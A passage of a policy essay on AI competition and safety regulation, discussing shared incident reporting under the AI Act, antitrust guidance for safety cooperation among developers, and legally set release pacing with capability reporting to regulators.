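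A dominant supplier is likely to see rare faults first. If developers shared reports of serious incidents, smaller rivals could check their own models for the same faults, and regulators would depend less on evidence from customers. The AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but Burnat and Davidson warn that a duty with narrow scope or weak follow-up would achieve little. Reports that explain how to exploit a fault should go to developers and regulators first, so that the fault can be fixed before criminals learn about it.

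Regulators could issue antitrust guidance stating which safety talks are legal. Gan points out that US courts already judge qualifying research ventures and work on technical standards under a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Guidance could build on this to protect the exchange of test methods and warnings about dangerous behaviour, while still barring talks about prices and customers. According to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

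An agreement to delay releases is harder to protect, because it limits what customers can buy and could hide an attempt to keep prices high. A government could instead set a common pace by law, so that developers wouldn't have to agree on one, but it would have to detect secret acceleration. Developers could report their internal models' capabilities to the regulator. This would make cheating less attractive by helping the regulator detect it sooner, and it wouldn't reveal commercial secrets to rivals.
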